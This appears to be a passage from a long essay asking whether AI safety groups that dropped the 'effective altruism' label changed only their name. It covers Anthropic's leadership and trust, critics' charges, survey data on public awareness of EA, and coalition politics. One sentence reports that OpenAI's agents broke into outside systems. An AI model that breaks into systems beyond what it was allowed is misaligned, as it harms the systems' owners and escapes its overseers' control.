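A "yes" to any of them is some evidence of a substantive break.

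| Case | Content | Control and money | Newcomers | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free software to open source | Arguments changed, code and most licenses didn't | New organization, new corporate backers | Yes, including Netscape | Yes |
| "Creation" to "intelligent design" | No | Same publisher | Not in the drafts, but later in the movement | Some complaints |
| American Eugenics Society | Mostly changed earlier | Money changed about 20 years earlier | Unclear | No sign of one |
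| AI under other names | Changed for other reasons | Funding fell first | Not because of the name | No |

The tests give mixed results for open source. Whether the content changed depends on whether the content of free software is the software itself, in which case the change was cosmetic, as Perens suggested when he said the two names meant the same thing, or the reason for writing it, in which case Stallman was right that the new name stood for a different philosophy. The other three tests support Stallman's view. A new organization decided which licenses qualified, Netscape developed its own license with Raymond's help, and the two camps were still arguing years later. Perens's resignation is also easier to explain if more than the name had changed. The change is probably best described as a substantive break in aims and leadership that left the code almost untouched.

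The first and third tests give different results for intelligent design. The wider movement attracted people who had no part in the early drafts, such as the law professor Phillip Johnson and the biochemist Michael Behe, and they became its leading advocates. But new people can take up an old doctrine, so their arrival matters only if they change something. The fourth test can also mislead. Some young-earth creationists complained that intelligent design left out the Bible, although the movement tried to keep their support by postponing arguments about the age of the earth. Believers may object to a new name because they care about the old words, even when the argument is the same.

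The evidence from around 1972 suggests that the eugenics society's name change was cosmetic. Osborn's time as secretary is recorded as ending that year, but this may only be because the archivists stopped counting when the old name ended. Over fifty years, however, the same tests show real changes in the society's work and funding. An organization can therefore change its beliefs long before its name, and people who look only at the year of the new name will miss the earlier change.

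The AI researchers' change of name was cosmetic by all four tests, yet few people would accuse them of anything worse than caution. A cosmetic change is deceptive only if it hides something the audience has a reason to know. An agency that paid for a speech recognizer lost very little if the engineers never used the term "AI". But the parents in Dover had a constitutional right to keep their children's public school from promoting a religious doctrine, and the new wording made it harder for them to see that the book contained one.

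The first test, whether the content changed, should count most, because the other three are mainly indirect ways of answering it. It is also the hardest to apply. Forrest could compare drafts only because a lawsuit had forced the publisher to hand them over. Outsiders judging a textbook publisher or an AI safety group seldom have that kind of access, so they usually have to start with things an organization can't easily hide, such as its funders, its board and its former members' complaints.

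## The charge that only the name has changed

Critics of AI safety groups seldom have anything like the drafts of *Of Pandas and People* to work from, so those who say that only the name has changed usually argue from careers, marriages and grants. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The people who worked on AI risk as effective altruists are still working on it, often with money from the same donors.
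2. Their aims are the same as before.
3. They have stopped using the EA name in public, or they work for organizations whose names never included it.
4. The public has a good reason to want to know about the connection.
5. So the new names hide something the public should know.

The first three premises describe a cosmetic change, which can be made openly. When Open Philanthropy renamed its Longtermism team in 2023, it gave the old name in a footnote to the job advertisement, so an attentive applicant could hardly have been misled. A change is deceptive only if the audience has a reason to care about it and someone leaves the audience with a false impression.

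An organization can really change and still mislead people about its past. A company might get new owners, directors and aims, and then play down where it came from. Critics tend to mistake evasive answers for proof that nothing has changed, while defenders tend to mistake real changes for proof that the answers were honest.

Critics also tend to use "EA organization" in the broad sense, which covers founders and funders, while spokespeople use it in the narrow one, so both can be telling the truth in the same news story.

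### Critics of EA's ideas

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, made an early version of the charge in Wired in November 2022, a few weeks after FTX collapsed. She argued that EA and its wealthy supporters were promoting a dangerous version of "AI safety" and fueling the development of harmful systems in the name of saving humanity. She wasn't writing about people who had dropped the label, but if she is right, someone who stops saying "effective altruism" and starts saying "AI safety" is only using a different name for the same project.

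Her argument is strongest against the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both took EA donors' money, and both now build the most powerful AI systems they can. The argument is weaker for the whole field, because people who came through EA now want opposite things. Holly Elmore of PauseAI wants to stop Anthropic from building its most powerful models, while Holden Karnofsky works there.

Émile Torres, who calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization", also questions the honesty of EA's leaders, comparing them to televangelists who preach modesty and live in luxury. Effective Ventures, the umbrella body for the Centre for Effective Altruism, bought an Oxfordshire mansion for about $18.5 million, and Torres says most members found out only because of a tweet. Citing a whistleblower at a public relations firm, Torres also says that MacAskill had up to $10 million to promote a book while he was telling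 television viewers that he gave away half his income. Both claims could be true, since a promotional budget isn't income, but viewers might have wanted to know about the budget too.

If Torres is right about these episodes, people should be cautious about EA leaders' descriptions of themselves. The episodes are weak evidence about Anthropic, whose founders didn't buy the mansion. But Torres also makes a prediction that people will be able to check, that Anthropic's share offering will bring billions of dollars to EA. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, the company has promised 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, which will give to philanthropic organizations and may also help workers who lose their jobs to AI. At the initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is about $75 billion. Torres's case will look much stronger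 if most of the money goes to EA groups than if it goes to laid-off workers.

Venkatesh Rao sets labels aside in making the charge. Rao says arguments about who belongs to EA soon become "scholastic", and what matters is who has been "formed by a recognizable complex of ideas and methods" and acts on it. Rao thinks such people are good at expressing doubt as a number, such as 60 percent instead of 80, but bad at doubting the framework behind the number, including its assumptions about what has value and who is entitled to set priorities.

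By this standard, Dario Amodei was thinking like an effective altruist in 2010, whatever he called himself. That year he wrote a guest post for GiveWell about where to give $10,000. As Shultz recounts, he leaned toward a group that worked on adult tuberculosis over one that vaccinated African children, because he thought an adult's death was "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". (He later changed his mind.) If an adult's death is twice as bad, the tuberculosis group is the better choice even when each life it saves costs almost twice as much. Shultz finds this sort of calculation "unbecoming", although public health agencies make similar comparisons when they divide up a budget.

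Rao's approach makes it pointless to hide behind a new name, but it also makes EA almost impossible to leave. EA ideas surely helped shape Dan Hendrycks, who wants the US government to block the influence of utilitarians at AI companies. If he is still part of what Rao calls the EA formation, then we can infer very little about what people want from the fact that they belong to it.

### Humans First

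Writers on the American right make more specific claims, which are easier to test. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* is about Humans First, a group that holds town halls, supports state laws on AI and presents itself as a nonpartisan movement of "everyday people". The article says that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, who both worked at the Center for AI Safety, incorporated the group in California and set up a companion lobbying body two months later. It also says that the center has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, and that neither founder appears on the Humans First website.

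Anyone can look up who signed a corporation's incorporation papers in California's public register. But an incorporator may have no further role, and the directors are the ones who matter. American charities must also publish annual tax returns that list their directors, though not their donors' names.

If The Dossier has these facts right, the group should have included a line on its website saying that two employees of a national AI safety organization started it. People who attend a town hall held by "everyday people" have good reason to want to know that.

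The claims about money are weaker. The $12 million went to the founders' employer, and The Dossier doesn't trace any of it to Humans First. It also calls the Center for AI Safety an EA organization, which is defensible only in the broad sense. The center took money from EA's largest funder, but its director, Hendrycks, is one of EA's harshest critics.

The word "astroturf" combines two accusations, that the organizers are hidden and that the supporters are fake. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two prominent conservative broadcasters, signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which came out of a January 2026 meeting of about 90 political and civic leaders in New Orleans. The Dossier concedes that their fear of AI may well be genuine, and says the organizers "harvested" such views rather than creating them. If so, at least some of the support is real, even if the organizers were hidden.

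Joe Allen, a close associate of Bannon's, co-founded Humans First and is now listed as a senior fellow. That title doesn't show whether he can vote on what the group does, which partly determines whether its conservatives are partners or are there for appearances. The article offers the least evidence for its largest claim, that the whole effort is a means of censorship. The Dossier quotes no provision that would restrict what anyone may say.

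### The letter from AI company employees

In July 2026, about 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. A week earlier, OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed that OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems. Wang's investigation of the letter in the student-run Stanford Review, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), describes a "premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists. It focuses on two nonprofits that helped organize the letter, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI.

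The evidence tying Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, to EA is fairly good. According to Wang, Hedley has had an EA Forum account since 2015, spoke at EA Global in 2016, and was a director at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. He also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Wang adds that Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, but the fund's staff resigned in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley became a director at Longview, so this is not evidence about him.

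The evidence about Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, is poor. Adler once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute. Wang calls its founder, Jason Crawford, a "fellow effective altruist" but gives no source. Adler also donated to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, a political committee that gets most of its money from Public First, which in turn gets most of its money from Anthropic. These donations show that Adler and Anthropic supported the same committee, but they don't show any payment from Anthropic to Adler.

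Wang also points out that two congressmen introduced AI bills within two days of the disclosure, and both had accepted donations from Anthropic. One bill was an amended version of an existing proposal, so its sponsor didn't have to write it from scratch. American companies can't legally give to federal candidates from their own funds, and the contributor rankings Wang cites combine gifts from a company's employees and its political committee. An AI company's staff have obvious reasons to donate to politicians who write AI laws, whether or not the staff care about effective altruism.

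Guidelight and Encode openly supported the letter, and Wang found Encode's funders on Encode's own website. Even if every link were solid, Wang would need evidence that some signers misunderstood the letter, or wouldn't have signed if they had known about Hedley's past, to show that the organizers had used them. People who work at AI companies are among the least likely to be shocked that someone in AI safety once spoke at EA Global.

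### What Anthropic's leaders have said

Anthropic is the most important case, and many of its accusers are effective altruists. The forum post that objected to the 2025 Wired interview listed ties beyond the pledges and investors already described. Dario Amodei had lived in a group house with Karnofsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano while Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. The company's first stated value was to make decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run". The post's writer would have been satisfied with an answer like "yes, many people at Anthropic are motivated by EA principles", and trusted the company less for not giving one.

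Daniela Amodei told Wired three things about EA, which should be judged separately. One was that she was "not the expert". A forum user called this a lie, because she is married to Karnofsky and would probably win a quiz on EA. Another replied that marrying an expert doesn't make someone an expert. The statement may be literally true, because "the expert" sets a high bar, but it is misleading because many readers would conclude that she knew little about EA. Shultz quotes the couple's 2017 wedding website, which says they were "both excited about effective altruism".

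She also said that she didn't identify with the terminology, which is fair. People can be excited about an idea without wanting its label, and they can change their minds in eight years. Her third remark, that "effective altruism" was "a bit of an outdated term", was unconvincing, because the Centre for Effective Altruism was still running conferences under that name and attendance at its programs grew that year.

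Amanda Askell said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, but that EA was "not a theme of the organization". How fair that is depends on what Anthropic is compared with. An employee who identifies with EA wrote on the forum that the company was "vastly more EA-flavored" than almost any other large company and vastly less so than actual EA organizations. The employee knew many other effective altruists there, thought the quotations were misleading on their own, and wouldn't have said them. Askell wasn't hiding much about her own ties to EA, since a commenter noted that her personal website prominently mentioned her Giving What We Can membership.

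Dario Amodei gave a better answer in 2023, two years before the Wired profile, when he told a New York Times podcast that he didn't consider himself an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". He declined the label but admitted the influence. More recently he has insisted in press interviews that he isn't a member, according to Curi and Caputo. EA has no members in the ordinary sense, so that denial is almost impossible to disprove and tells a listener almost nothing. A denial of "any link" to EA would be false, but that phrase comes from an AFP photo caption and isn't a quotation from Amodei.

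Some forum users thought the complaint was overblown, because the two quotations came to 44 words and a reporter had chosen them. The article also mentioned Karnofsky, MacAskill and the early investors, so Wired's readers learned about the connection. The post's writer replied that the reporter deserved credit for this, not the company. Another commenter was surprised that anyone found the quotations surprising, saying that executives of companies worth tens of billions of dollars almost always talk like this. On that view, the quotations show that Anthropic behaves like other big companies, which is a bit disappointing for anyone who hoped for more.

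Several others thought it unfair to hold someone's wedding website against them. One defender answered that the page had an audience of hundreds and no promise of confidentiality, and that an AI executive's view of EA is a matter of public interest. That seems right for the president of Anthropic, but a forum user who recruits for senior jobs at EA organizations said that a number of candidates had declined because they didn't want strangers on the forum scrutinizing their personal lives.

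### Who controls Anthropic

Who runs Anthropic matters more than how carefully it answers reporters. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and in 2025 the forum post named three trustees, all with EA ties. Zachary Robinson ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, Neil Buddy Shah had been a managing director at GiveWell, and Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had supported for many years. One commenter disputed Bahl's inclusion because she had worked in global health since before EA existed. But he accepted that the link was stronger than he had first thought, since Open Philanthropy seemed to have been Evidence Action's main funder for many years.

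Only Shah is still a trustee. As of 21 October 2026, the trustees were Shah, who chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Kahn reports that a fifth seat had been vacant since August, when a former California judge left it for a job at Anthropic. Trustees elect their own successors, so people with EA ties probably helped choose colleagues who had no such ties.

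The trust is less powerful than it sounds. It fills four of the board's seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Dario and Daniela Amodei held two of the others, and a director chosen by investors held the third. But in early October one of the trust's seats was empty. If its three directors had voted against the other three, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie as chief executive. The trust's governing agreement wasn't public, so outsiders couldn't tell what else might limit the trustees.

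The share offering gave the founders more formal power. Anthropic states in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies file before selling shares to the public, that a single special share will carry 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. A firm belonging to the seven co-founders holds that share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

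The "same people" premise is wrong about the trust, whose trustees no longer include the chief executive of an organization run by effective altruists. But it holds for the founders, since Dario Amodei, an early signer of the Giving What We Can pledge, and his sister, who was once excited about EA, still run Anthropic.

### Applying the four tests

The tests from earlier movements are whether the content changed, whether control or money changed, whether newcomers gained a say, and whether people who kept the old name split off. The results differ by organization.

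| Organization | Content | Control and money | Newcomers | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, since 2021 | Same stated concern, much larger business | Same founders, new trustees, far more outside money | Yes, as trustees and directors | No, though EA critics object to evasive answers |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | No change | Same leaders and main donors, more outside money | Other donors can join its funds | No sign of one |
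| METR, since 2022 | Little change | Left its parent organization | Unclear | No sign of one |
| Encode, since 2020 | Yes, from biased algorithms toward advanced AI | Names its funders | Unclear | No sign of one |
| Humans First | Too new to compare | Founders from the Center for AI Safety, directors unclear | Allen co-founded it, present power unclear | No sign of one |

Anthropic never had "effective altruism" in its name, so applying the tests means comparing the company today with the company in its early years. Its funding has changed the most. Mowshowitz puts the total it has raised at $141 billion, and FTX's $500 million investment is about a third of one percent of that. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are now among its large investors.

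Anthropic's stated concern has changed much less. In its filing, the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Any prospective investor can read this warning, which counts against the idea that the company is hiding its beliefs. But Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and makes the danger sound smaller than the company thinks it is. He suspects that Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

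The company also still hires people who developed EA's thinking about AI. Joe Carlsmith, who joined in 2025 to work on Claude's character, had led the Open Philanthropy team that examined the main beliefs behind the organization's choice of causes. He recalls an early summary of the ideas they were testing as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". People who use Claude have a reason to care about its designers' moral views, and the published principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow are better evidence of those views than Carlsmith's previous job.

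A critic of METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has focused on the wrong connection. After Dario Amodei proposed giving METR's staff employee-like access to AI companies, *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026), in the New York Post, objected that METR calls itself independent but "traces its roots directly back to key figures in Effective Altruism". METR did begin inside the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. But people who rely on METR's reports should worry instead that Christiano and Amodei were once housemates. That connection would matter just as much without any link to EA, because an evaluator needs to be independent of the company it evaluates.

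Encode has moved closer to the concerns of EA donors, so it does not fit the charge that an old EA group has merely taken a new name. It began in 2020 as Encode Justice, a student campaign against a California plan to replace cash bail with risk-scoring algorithms. It later dropped "Justice" from its name and took up the dangers of advanced AI. A critic could fairly ask whether those donors' money led to the change of subject.

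### History, money and control

The usual defense is that sharing a history with EA doesn't mean being controlled by it, and that funding an organization doesn't mean directing it. The first point is correct for Anthropic. No EA organization appears to have a vote on its board, and no outside leader of the movement could order Dario Amodei to do anything. But the founders can act on beliefs they already hold without instructions from the movement. The defense therefore answers the claim that EA controls Anthropic, but not the claim that people shaped by EA control it, which is what Rao, and probably Torres, mean.

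The second half is easier to support in some cases than others. The Center for AI Safety's attacks on effective altruism show that Open Philanthropy's funding didn't make the center agree with it about EA. The money might still have influenced which research the center did, since an organization can depend on a funder it criticizes, especially a tolerant one.

Evidence that one organization directs another would have to concern decisions, such as a funder choosing the director, blocking a report, or ending a grant after a disagreement. Elmore's complaint about Open Philanthropy's hold over Rethink Priorities is an accusation of this kind. If others confirmed it, it would be much more damaging than a list of old jobs and conference talks. For Humans First, the equivalent would be an email or board minute in which someone at the Center for AI Safety told the group what to campaign for, and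 The Dossier hasn't produced one.

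## What surveys and experiments show about the label

The reputation argument for dropping the EA label depends on two assumptions, that outsiders have heard of EA and that they think less of people who use the name. Rethink Priorities, the research organization where Holly Elmore used to work, has tested both on the American public since 2022. It isn't a neutral pollster, since its clients include Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, according to its funding proposal *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*. But it explains its methods in detail, and a promoter of the movement wouldn't invent its main finding, that hardly anyone has heard of EA.

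### How many people have heard of EA

Polls that ask people whether they know about effective altruism overstate how many do. In 2023 the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans and reported that 22 percent were familiar with it. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, a reply from Rethink Priorities, argued that this was very unlikely to be true. People recognize the words "effective" and "altruism" and assume they have heard the phrase before, or confuse it with an idea from biology such as reciprocal altruism. When the researchers asked about "globally neutral advocacy", a term they had made up, over 12 percent of respondents claimed to have heard of it.

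Rethink Priorities asks people who claim to know what EA means to explain it in their own words. A vague reference to the movement's ideas meets its looser standard, but the stricter one requires mention of something unmistakable, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or a person or scandal connected with EA.

| Survey of US adults | Sample | Claim to have heard of EA | Looser standard | Stricter standard |
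|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 1,300 | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
| February–April 2025 | About 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | About 1% |

The apparent decline may not be real, because the researchers added checks after 2022 to catch people who looked up a definition during the survey, and the 2023 sample was small. They found no reliable change between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025. There is no sign that the FTX scandal made EA widely known.

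One reader of *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* thought even the 2022 figures were much too high, since 2.6 percent would mean that more than 6 million American adults had heard of EA. The reader suggested 0.1 percent. A member of the survey team replied that, at that rate, only about 50 people would have heard of EA for each person moderately involved in it, even though most people who hear of a movement never join.

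Awareness of EA is higher among the people AI safety groups tend to deal with. In 2022, 11.7 percent of Americans with a graduate degree met the looser standard, compared with 3.7 percent of those who had only finished high school. In 2025, men were two to three times as likely as women to know about EA, and people who had attended elite universities knew more about it than other university attendees.

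### What people think of EA

In the 2025 survey, Rethink Priorities found that 65 to 70 percent of people who knew about EA viewed it positively and 20 to 28 percent viewed it negatively. These percentages rest on a small sample, because only 1 to 2 percent of the 5,600 respondents, or about 56 to 112 people, knew about EA. Together, the results suggest that between 0.2 and 0.6 percent of American adults both know what EA is and dislike it. Even if the true negative share were twice as large, a group that campaigns among the general public would rarely meet someone who dislikes EA.

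Among respondents who met the stricter standard, those who had also heard of FTX viewed EA less favorably, giving it an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from those who hadn't. The scandal may well have caused the difference, but people who remember a failed crypto exchange probably follow technology and business news more closely and might have disliked EA anyway. The share of respondents who said they had heard of FTX fell from 19 percent in summer 2024 to 16 percent in early 2025.

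Other surveys from soon after the collapse also found little damage to EA's reputation among outsiders. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a June 2023 summary of the evidence, describes a campus survey that ran from November 2022 to February 2023. Of the 233 students who had encountered EA, only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when they explained what EA was or where they had heard of it. A commenter pointed out that these questions could miss a change in opinion. A student who heard of EA from a friend in 2021 could think much less of it after the fraud and still answer without mentioning FTX. Asking students whether they had any concerns about EA would have been better.

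Rethink Priorities also gave people who hadn't heard of EA a short description of it, which mentioned AI as one of the risks the movement works on. In 2025, 57 percent reacted positively, 36 percent were neutral and 7 percent reacted negatively. Democrats were more positive than Republicans (67 percent against 50). Opinion was slightly less favorable than in 2024, with the largest declines among Republicans, older people and people with less education.

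All these figures predate the Trump administration's attacks on EA in September 2026, so they don't show whether the attacks would neutralize the movement or give it "the biggest platform it's ever had", as Forlini asked at the time. The 2025 results are probably most out of date for Republicans, whose opinion of EA was already falling before officials in their own party told them to oppose it. Awareness of EA, which was very low, could also have risen a lot since 2025.

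### Tests of other names

In 2024, Rethink Priorities ran three pilot studies of how people react to names and descriptions connected with EA. In one, about 2,100 Americans rated a list of ideas. The researchers randomly chose whether each person saw only the names, only the descriptions, or both. "Longtermism" did badly in all three versions, while "global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well. Open Philanthropy had replaced "longtermism" with "global catastrophic risks" in its team names in 2023. It gave other reasons for the change, but the new name was probably also more popular.

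In another study, about 1,200 British adults saw names and descriptions together. They liked AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction most. They liked effective altruism only slightly less, about as much as action on climate change, and longtermism far less. An AI safety group might therefore gain some public support by dropping "longtermism", but it would gain very little by dropping "effective altruism".

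The remaining study tested milder and stronger descriptions of the same causes on about 1,400 Americans. For AI, the milder description was about making advanced systems safe through research and regulation, and the stronger one was about threats that could lead to human extinction. People generally preferred the milder descriptions. The gap was large for factory farming and AI welfare, but there was hardly any for pandemics, even though the stronger description mentioned the destruction of humanity. How a group describes its work may therefore affect its popularity more than whether it mentions EA.

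Before the results came out, users of the prediction site Manifold bet on six of the comparisons and got four wrong. They gave "effective giving" a 72 percent chance of beating "AI safety" in Britain, for example. These errors are a reason to distrust confident guesses about which names the public likes, including those of people who have dropped the EA label. The researchers also warned against relying heavily on these pilots, because the samples were too small to detect small differences and different descriptions might have produced different results.

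In a later experiment, *Framing EA*, Prasad and Moss (2025) tested slogans for the movement's website. In surveys of 1,453 and 1,006 Americans, people responded better to "do the most good" than to "do good better". This finding may help EA recruit, but every slogan was for effective altruism, so the results don't show how the movement's name compares with any other.

Safety researchers need to know whether an audience would trust the same warning about AI less if it came from an effective altruist. None of these experiments measures that, because people who rate a name on a list are judging an idea rather than a person giving a warning. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same warning and varying only how the author is introduced.

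### What effective altruists did after FTX

The FTX collapse had a much larger effect inside the movement. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers a December 2022 survey of the community, run with the Centre for Effective Altruism. About half the respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about EA's leaders, its central organizations or the community itself, and over 30 percent had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leadership. Among the 951 people who rated their satisfaction with EA both before and after the collapse, 43 percent gave a lower score afterward and 4 percent a higher one. Two-thirds of the decreases were one point out of ten.

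Average satisfaction with the community was 7.26 out of ten in 2020 and 6.95 among people who answered the *EA Survey 2022* after the collapse. By 2024 it had risen to 7.11. However, members who left in disgust are unlikely to fill in a survey about the community, so the recovery may partly reflect who remained.

The best evidence on the label itself comes from Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, who surveyed 398 members of the community between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. They asked which EA activities people had stopped doing:

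| What respondents had stopped doing | Share |
|---|---|
| Referring to "EA", while still promoting its projects or ideas | 31% |
| Promoting EA, temporarily | 15% |
| Using online EA spaces | 6.8% |
| Promoting EA projects or ideas, permanently | 6.3% |
| Attending EA events | 5.5% |
| Working on any EA projects | 4.3% |
| Donating to EA projects | 2.5% |

Respondents were much more likely to have given up the name than the community or their donations. About 12 times as many had stopped saying "EA" as had stopped donating. Moss and colleagues warn that people who had withdrawn from EA probably didn't answer, so the figures in the lower rows are likely to be underestimates. The sample also covers EA as a whole rather than AI safety. Still, the survey shows that the behavior Reardon described, quietly dropping the term while carrying on with the work, is common.

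Of the respondents who explained why they were dissatisfied with EA, 22 percent objected to how the movement chose its causes, often because they thought it paid too much attention to AI. Thirteen percent called FTX a very important reason, and 4 percent said the same of the OpenAI board crisis.

The 2024 EA Survey also asked how comfortable people felt telling others about their involvement. It had roughly 1,850 respondents, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*. On a five-point scale, 53 percent chose one of the two most comfortable answers, so nearly half of the people still close enough to EA to take its survey were lukewarm or uncomfortable about mentioning it. The survey didn't establish whether others would have minded.

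### Evidence from other movements

Social psychologists have studied how activists' reputations affect their causes, although not with EA or AI safety. In *The Ironic Impact of Activists*, Nadia Bashir and colleagues (2013) first asked 228 Americans to describe typical feminists and environmentalists. The descriptions were mostly negative, and environmentalists were seen as militant and eccentric. In a later experiment, 140 people read an article urging them to live more sustainably. Some were told that its author was a stereotypical environmentalist who held rallies outside laboratories. These readers were less willing to take the advice than those told that the author was a milder environmentalist or told nothing about the author's activism.

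Readers resist the message because they dislike the kind of person they take the author to be and don't want to resemble that person. A safety researcher who uses the EA label could meet the same resistance, but only if the audience already has an unflattering picture of effective altruists, and most Americans don't have one. The experiment also varied the environmentalist's behavior, not just a label. Dropping the EA label won't help much if the audience is put off by somebody who talks constantly about extinction.

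For *Disavowing Social Identities* (2004), Alyssa Zucker surveyed female university graduates. Women who accepted basic feminist beliefs, such as equal pay for equal work, but rejected the feminist label reported less activism for women's rights than women who accepted both. One possible explanation is that a shared name makes people feel responsible for a cause, which would support Reardon's fear that people who drop the EA label will drift. But activism could equally lead women to adopt the name, and a survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right. The comparison is also weakest for professionals, because someone paid to work on AI safety every day doesn't need a label to remind them to do it.

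*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 participants in total, on whether an extreme group hurts its more moderate allies. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and another group in the same movement. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical by contrast, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical demands without radical tactics didn't have this effect.

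This finding seems to be evidence against the fear that a disreputable group always harms the rest of its movement, but it applies poorly to EA, whose problem is a donor's fraud and some unpopular ideas, and whose members mostly write reports and give away money. It applies better to protest groups, although PauseAI's demonstrations are far milder than the tactics in the experiments. The moderates also benefited because participants could tell the two groups apart. An AI safety institute that has the same funder as EA, and staff who used to work at EA organizations, might find it harder to seem distinct from EA.

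Bashir's and Simpson's results are compatible, since a radical can lose an argument and still make a moderate ally look reasonable.

### Technology workers and policymakers

The general public is the only outside audience anyone has measured well, and it matters least to most safety organizations. They depend more on engineers who might join them, companies that might adopt their methods, and officials who might take their advice, all of whom are much more likely to have heard of EA. To use invented numbers, if half of the congressional staff who work on AI policy know about EA and a quarter of those dislike it, one in eight would hold the label against a visitor, compared with one in several hundred members of the public.

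The evidence on technology workers is little more than guesses, such as Reardon's about how many of them have heard of EA. A commenter on the June 2023 summary asked whether anyone planned to survey the Bay Area technology scene, machine learning researchers or academics at leading universities. The commenter suspected that these groups had a much worse opinion of EA than the public did. Someone replied that such a survey would be useful but that they knew of no plans for one.

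The evidence about policymakers is hearsay. The same summary mentions claims that people in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX, but one of its writers guessed that effective altruists in policy overestimate how much outsiders care about the movement's troubles. Alix Pham's account of speakers who declined her invitations suggests the opposite. Both could be right, because people may avoid the label for fear that others will mind it, even if few others do mind.

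Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment that sends 400 congressional staffers the same briefing on AI risk and tells half of them, chosen at random, that its author belongs to the EA movement. If about half the staffers who weren't told this trusted the briefing, the sample would usually be large enough to detect a fall in trust of 14 percentage points among those who were. Persuading 400 staffers to take part would be hard, and a smaller effect would go unnoticed. Rethink Priorities may already have run something similar, since over 80 percent of its survey team's projects are private commissions and they include tests of names for organizations. If so, a few safety groups know more about the label's effects than they have published.

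## Working with conservatives, AI ethics researchers and other outsiders

An AI safety group that wants a law passed usually needs help from people with no background in effective altruism, such as a senator's staff, a union or a church. The group's label affects what these people think they are joining. If a visitor tells a Senate aide that she is an effective altruist, and he knows the term, he may conclude that she isn't there for the money and probably donates some of her own. He may also conclude that she has the same funder as the last few people who spoke to him about AI.

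People also associate labels with unrelated opinions. Suppose 70 percent of a congregation would support a law requiring safety tests for AI, but they associate the group asking for their help with open borders, abortion rights and shrimp welfare. If each of these puts off a tenth of the remaining supporters, support falls to 51 percent, although nobody has changed their mind about AI.

Opponents can make voters angry about effective altruism (EA), whose best-known donor went to prison, much more easily than about a safety test. Forlini calls EA a textbook target for Trump in some ways, citing a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of EA members leaned left, 75 percent were white and 69 percent were male.

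### AI ethics researchers

AI ethics researchers study the harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions about jobs and credit. They share AI safety groups' distrust of AI companies and support for more regulation, which makes them potential allies. But they were among the sharpest critics of an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The letter, which more than 30,000 people signed, asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. The critics thought it gave far too much attention to speculative dangers and ignored damage the industry was already doing.

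*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety researchers, but warns that both camps are stereotypes that many researchers don't fit. Some ethics researchers blame AI safety's concerns on TESCREAL, their name for a family of ideologies that includes effective altruism and longtermism and that they trace to eugenics. Others complain that safety researchers are too alike, get too much of the money and have conflicts of interest. Safety researchers reply that their critics dismiss the risk of losing control of AI without good arguments, and that working only on present harms could be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

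Dropping the EA label would remove only a small part of the disagreement between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. A safety researcher who came from cybersecurity and was never involved in EA can truthfully say that the TESCREAL charge doesn't apply to them. But Bristow and colleagues find deeper disagreements. Ethics researchers generally think the chance of AI escaping human control in the foreseeable future is negligible. They also tend to give priority to people who are already badly off, whereas safety researchers tend to count everyone equally, including future generations.

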